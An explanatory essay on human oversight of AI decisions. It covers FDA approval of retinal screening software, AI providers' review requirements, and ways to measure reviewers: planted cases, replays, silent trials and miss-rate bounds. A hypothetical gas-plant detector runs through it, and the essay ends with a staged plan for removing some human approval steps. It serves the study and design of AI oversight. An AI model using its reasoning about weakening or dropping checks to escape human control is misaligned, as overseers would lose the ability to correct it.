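In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized an AI system that can act without a person checking each case. The system, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A clinic can use it without an eye specialist to interpret the photographs. It either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, it gives no result.

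The regulator required a check of the product rather than of each patient's result. In a trial with 900 patients, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, the software had to detect the disease in clearly more than 85% of patients who had it and correctly rule it out in more than 82.5% of those who didn't. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The researchers compared its answers with those of a specialist center that used wider photographs and another kind of eye scan, so the reference was partly a separate measurement and not just another opinion on the same pictures.

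The arrangement still catches false alarms better than missed cases. A specialist examines the patients whom the software refers and can correct a false alarm. But about one in eight patients with the disease gets a negative result and might not be checked again for a year. That delay is more acceptable for a disease that usually develops slowly than it would be for a gas leak.

This kind of approval also depends on the software staying the same and being used on patients similar to those in the trial. A company can't assume that the trial results apply to a new camera or a substantially different model.

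### What AI companies ask of their customers

Companies that sell access to models set their own conditions. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's usage policy applies extra requirements to consumer services in fields such as law, health care and insurance. If the model gives advice or makes decisions that directly affect people, a qualified professional must review the result before it is final.

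OpenAI's usage policies from October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas "without human review". These include medicine, law enforcement, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibits automated decisions without "human supervision" in fields such as employment, health care and housing when those decisions seriously harm people's rights.

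These terms differ in what they require. Anthropic's require a review before the decision takes effect. "Review" in OpenAI's policy could mean approval in advance, but a customer might argue that a weekly audit is enough. "Supervision" in Google's could mean a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

These requirements can also conflict with good engineering. Suppose the plant uses one of OpenAI's models to report leaks, and a gas sensor has to confirm each report before the valve closes. The sensor may be a far better check than an operator looking at the same gray smudge, but it is not human review. If closing the valve counts as a high-stakes decision about critical infrastructure, the plant might breach OpenAI's policy by relying on the sensor, even though a less reliable check by the operator might satisfy it.

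A provider can suspend a customer who breaks its terms, but it usually sees only the model's inputs and outputs, so it cannot easily tell whether a professional read the answer carefully or clicked "Approve" without reading it.

A government may also be able to make a provider remove its safeguards, or buy from another provider. In early 2026, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response as coercive. The White House memorandum then directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable, or block the use of, an AI system their missions depend on.

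### How good the check has to be

Most of these rules specify who checks, but few specify how independent the check must be. Only the retinal software had to meet a numerical standard.

| Rule | Required check | Independence | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems in general | A person who can override or stop the system | Not specified | No figure |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two competent people | "Separately", though they may be colleagues | No figure |
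| Maryland and Detroit, face matches | Other evidence against the person | The evidence must be independent | No figure |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of the weapon, and "appropriate" human judgment in its use | Officials from several offices review the weapon | Tests of the weapon, but no figure for its operators |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Human review or supervision | Not specified | No figure |
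| FDA, retinal software | A trial before sale | Specialists with additional images | Minimum rates for finding and ruling out disease |

The rules on face matches are the clearest about independence because they require further evidence, not just a second person. A detective who has to find a phone record or a fingerprint cannot comply by simply agreeing with the software. The AI Act's two-person rule is easier to apply to thousands of matches, but two people can comply with it and still make the same mistake.

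Laws can reasonably omit numerical limits on reviewers' error rates. A miss rate that suits a breast screening program would be absurd for a weapon, and lawmakers cannot set a figure for every use. Fixed figures could also encourage companies to test their reviewers on easy cases. But a law could let each company choose its own figure and still require it to measure how often its reviewers approve wrong actions and block right ones.

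*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on Article 14, describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could establish that the plant has a stop button, a trained operator and a warning about automation bias, but an operator who approves 95% of false alerts could pass it as easily as one who approves 5%. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, so a regulator could argue that the first operator's review falls short, but only if someone has measured how often that operator approves false alerts.

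## Testing a gate and deciding when to loosen it

The plant needs more than one number to measure how well its gate works. In the typical week described earlier, the operator approves 8 of 9 real alerts and 10 of 100 false ones. Suppose the engineers later learn which alerts were real.

| Measure | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Wrong actions stopped | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Right actions blocked | 1 of 9 (11%) |
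| Response time at peak load | 95% of verdicts within four minutes in the busiest hour |
| Alerts on which the operator overruled the system | 91 of 109 (83%), rightly in 90 of the 91 |
| Alerts on which system and operator were both wrong | 10 of 109 (9%) |

The operator's rejections are right 99% of the time because nearly everything the operator rejects is a false alert, but the gate still blocks action on one real leak in nine. The response-time measure has to count unanswered requests as late, and a yearly average would hide a surge. The last row counts needless closures, which a second look at the same pictures might not prevent.

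### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Suppose two plants each approve 90 of 100 alerts.

| | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts approved | 89 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| False alerts approved | 1 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |

A manager cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether an operator is reviewing alerts carefully. A careful operator at a plant with an accurate detector may approve nine in ten alerts, but so may an operator at another plant who approves that many whatever the picture shows, even though most of the alerts there are false.

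Hospitals have the same difficulty. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool reported in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have begun to defer to it, and the researchers could not tell which. Later scans could help settle this, but only 3.8% of patients had another within 30 days. Rejection rates also varied among individual radiologists, with some rejecting half of the reported clots and others almost none.

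### Finding out who was right

Acting on an alert can destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. If the valve closes and the plume disappears, the closure may have stopped a leak, or the plume may have been steam that drifted away. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this problem for a checker that can brake a driverless car. A safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise from data logged beforehand, and their answer depends on the simulation. At the plant, a prompt inspection with a handheld gas detector is better than a simulation.

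Audits have to cover rejected alerts as well as approved ones. The operator rejects 91 alerts a week, and one of them is for a real leak. If workers inspect a random 10 of the 91 each week, they will find about six real leaks a year. Each leak they find represents about nine rejected ones, so the engineers can estimate that the gate blocks alerts for roughly 50 real leaks a year.

### Planted cases

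Airports have long tested their screeners with planted images of threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on the images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing people. But the screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. An operator who catches 95% of planted leaks may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones.

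A reliable score takes many cases. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison when the images were hard enough. The researchers recommend a higher standard for a score that could affect someone's job, and meeting it took 214 images on average. If four operators at the plant split 20 planted leaks a week evenly, each would need about 43 weeks to reach that number.

Reviewers can also learn to recognize the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About 34% had a visible flaw or depicted an unrealistic scene. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. A reviewer at the plant might likewise recognize a test if a recorded plume pasted into the current picture blew against the wind. The airport's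 scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

Planted cases can improve detection of some hazards but not others. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for a rare T or O among similar letters, and added extra trials with known targets. How much people improved at finding a letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. If the plant's test cases include only large plumes at flanges, its operators may get no better at finding a small leak in a weld. The test cases should also include harmless steam to measure false alarms, since planted leaks measure only misses.

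### Replays, simulated faults and silent trials

Engineers can use recorded data to run the same hard cases through different versions of a gate. For *RoboVerify*, Liu, Kwok and colleagues (2026) collected 520 failures of a robot control model in simulators. They replayed each run exactly up to the failure, or to just before it if the damage was irreversible, and then let a language model take over. It proposed five actions at a time, and a fresh session of the same model chose one.

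On 120 of these runs, the robot recovered 44.2% of the time with this verifier and 20.0% of the time when software picked a proposal at random. The verifier's rate fell to 32.5% without a table of distances and positions calculated by ordinary code, so much of its benefit came from measured evidence. The test started only from failures, so it did not measure how often the verifier would disturb a robot that was doing well. Plain recordings are also limited because they don't respond to the gate's actions. For example, a recorded plume does not shrink when the gate slows the pumps.

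Engineers can also create faults that the recordings lack. They can freeze a camera feed, swap two camera labels, cut the connection just after an approval, or send 20 alerts at once. These tests cover only the faults that someone thought of.

A silent trial runs the gate on live data and records its verdicts without letting it act. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that it can measure accuracy, speed and technical reliability, but cannot directly show whether the system reduces people's workload. A silent trial also leaves automation bias untested. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in which radiologists could not see the AI's results. This protected patients, but the evaluation could not show how the radiologists would respond to a wrong suggestion.

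### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a gate has handled n independent hazards without a miss. If its true miss rate were x, the chance of such a record would be (1 − x)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest miss rate that the record leaves plausible:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Hazards without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 299 | 1% |
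| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 30,000 | 0.01% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that, for software agents, ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. Even a failure rate of 0.5% would produce five failures on average over 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Testing several limits at once requires more evidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them. With five limits, each would get 1%, and the number of clean cases required would rise from 30,000 to about 46,000.

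Only real or realistic hazards count toward a miss rate. The plant collects 30,000 camera readings in about three weeks, but only 9 real leaks a week reach the gate, so collecting 30,000 leaks would take 64 years. Planting another 20 leaks a week would reduce this to about 20 years, if they were as hard to judge as real ones. Driverless cars have the same problem. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that demonstrating very low accident rates through road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

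The cases must also be independent. A thousand frames of one leak are closer to one case than to a thousand. Salako and Muhammad add that even an unreliable system can have a clean record if conditions stay easy for a long time. In their most cautious calculations, confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, then falls because easy conditions could also explain a very long clean record.

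One miss raises the number of cases needed for a 0.01% bound from about 30,000 to about 47,000. The number may rise much further if the engineers consider the type of failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, an assessor who knew whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss needed about a thousand times as many further failure-free decisions as one who knew only that something had failed. Logs should therefore record false alarms and misses separately.

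### After a change of model, sensor or site

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. An update can introduce new errors, as Waymo's 2025 release did in handling school buses.

Evidence also becomes weaker when conditions change, though it can still have some value. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much a car's clean record in autumn and winter could support a claim about spring and summer. They assumed 90% confidence that the warmer months were no more dangerous. Under their cautious method, 1,000 clean scenarios from autumn and winter replaced only about 120 from spring and summer, even though the car, its software and the city stayed the same.

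| Change at the plant | What the engineers can reuse | New test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Recorded alerts with known causes | Replay them through the new model |
| New camera | Known leak and steam locations | Run both cameras side by side |
| New site | Test methods and fault scenarios | Run the gate silently through each season |

The engineers also need to remeasure how often the system and the verifier are wrong together, because a new model might be more accurate than the old one but share more of the verifier's errors.

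### The case for fewer checks

People can die when a gate delays or blocks a correct action. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite death rates above 30% for untreated blood clots in the lungs and below 10% for treated ones, so dismissing a real clot is dangerous.

A better detector also makes a check less useful. If a new model cut the plant's false alerts from 100 a week to 10, about 47% of alerts would be real. Under the earlier formula, a check on the valve stops being worthwhile when 48% of alerts are real, or 13% if waiting adds 5 units of harm for each real leak. For shutting down the whole site, the limit without any delay is 98%, so the same improvement would not justify removing that check. Waymo made a similar judgment when it began to reduce its cars' confirmation requests.

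Adding a person can also make the result worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

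| Human and AI together, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the result of the second comparison in the 2024 review depended on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. The human-AI combination gained 0.46 when the human was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

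These averages are a weak guide to any particular gate. Results varied widely, and only 171 of the 1,955 in the 2026 review included a test of the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though dividing the work may not have caused the improvement. An operator who checks the maintenance schedule may therefore add more than one who rereads the picture the AI has already read.

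Who makes the final decision may also matter. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized crossover study in which 11 radiologists each read 100 cases. They had to predict from MRI scans taken without contrast dye whether the dye would reveal a tumor.

| Who decided | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
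| Radiologist, after seeing the model's answer | 74.3% |
| Model alone | 82.4% |
| Model, after receiving the radiologist's answer | 84.1% |

Radiologists with the model's help were about eight percentage points less accurate than the model alone. The model was slightly more accurate when it was given the radiologists' answers, but the margins of error with and without them overlap heavily. A gate could similarly treat an operator's answer as one piece of evidence instead of a veto. The task was unusual, though, and radiologists may do better at work they perform every day.

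### The case for keeping them

The average result of a trial can look good because the trial was too small to include a rare disaster. Suppose that removing the operator improves the outcome of 9,999 of 10,000 alerts by 0.1 units each, but on the other alert allows an accident that does 5,000 units of harm. The plant is worse off overall, but a trial with 1,000 alerts would have about a 90% chance of missing the accident. An operator may be worth keeping for that one alert, even if the model is better on all the others.

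Shared errors are a second reason, since replacing the operator with a second model could remove the only check with different weaknesses.

People also want someone to be accountable for a harmful action. This is a good reason to assign responsibility, but a weaker reason to require approval of every action, because a named engineer can instead sign the decision to remove a check and the evidence for it.

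Keeping every check can also fail. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes users of OpenClaw, a software agent, who switch to unattended mode once approval requests arrive faster than they can read them, and from then on read none. Removing the least useful checks may be the best way to keep people's attention on the others.

### Loosening one action at a time

The plant can start with valve closures that the gas sensor has already confirmed, on lines where a needless closure does little harm. About 63% of these alerts are real, which is above the 48% limit. Asking an operator as well would raise the average loss from 0.37 to 0.67 units, mainly because the operator would reject some real leaks. The engineers could then proceed as follows:

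1. Before they look at any results, they write down the action, the 48% limit and the number of cases they will collect.
2. They run the looser rule silently beside the existing gate. After about seven weeks they have 100 confirmed alerts. If 63 were real, the true share is probably between 53% and 73%, so the rule passes.
3. They let the valve close without approval, but an operator can still stop it. The gas sensor and the pressure limit stay in place.
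4. Workers inspect the pump after every closure. Operators also judge a random tenth of the pictures without holding up the valve, so the plant can still measure their performance.
5. If more than half of the last 40 closures were needless, the controller automatically requires approval again. It does the same after any change of model, camera or gas sensor, until the new version has passed its own tests.

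If the true share of needless closures stays at 37%, a given set of 40 closures has only about a 3% chance of triggering the reversal. The plant will have to adjust such numbers from experience. In health care, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor and retire AI models in routine use.

A site shutdown should still require the two operators. The limit is 98%, and the engineers would need about 140 cases without a false alert to show that the system meets it. At three such alerts a year, collecting those cases would take 47 years.
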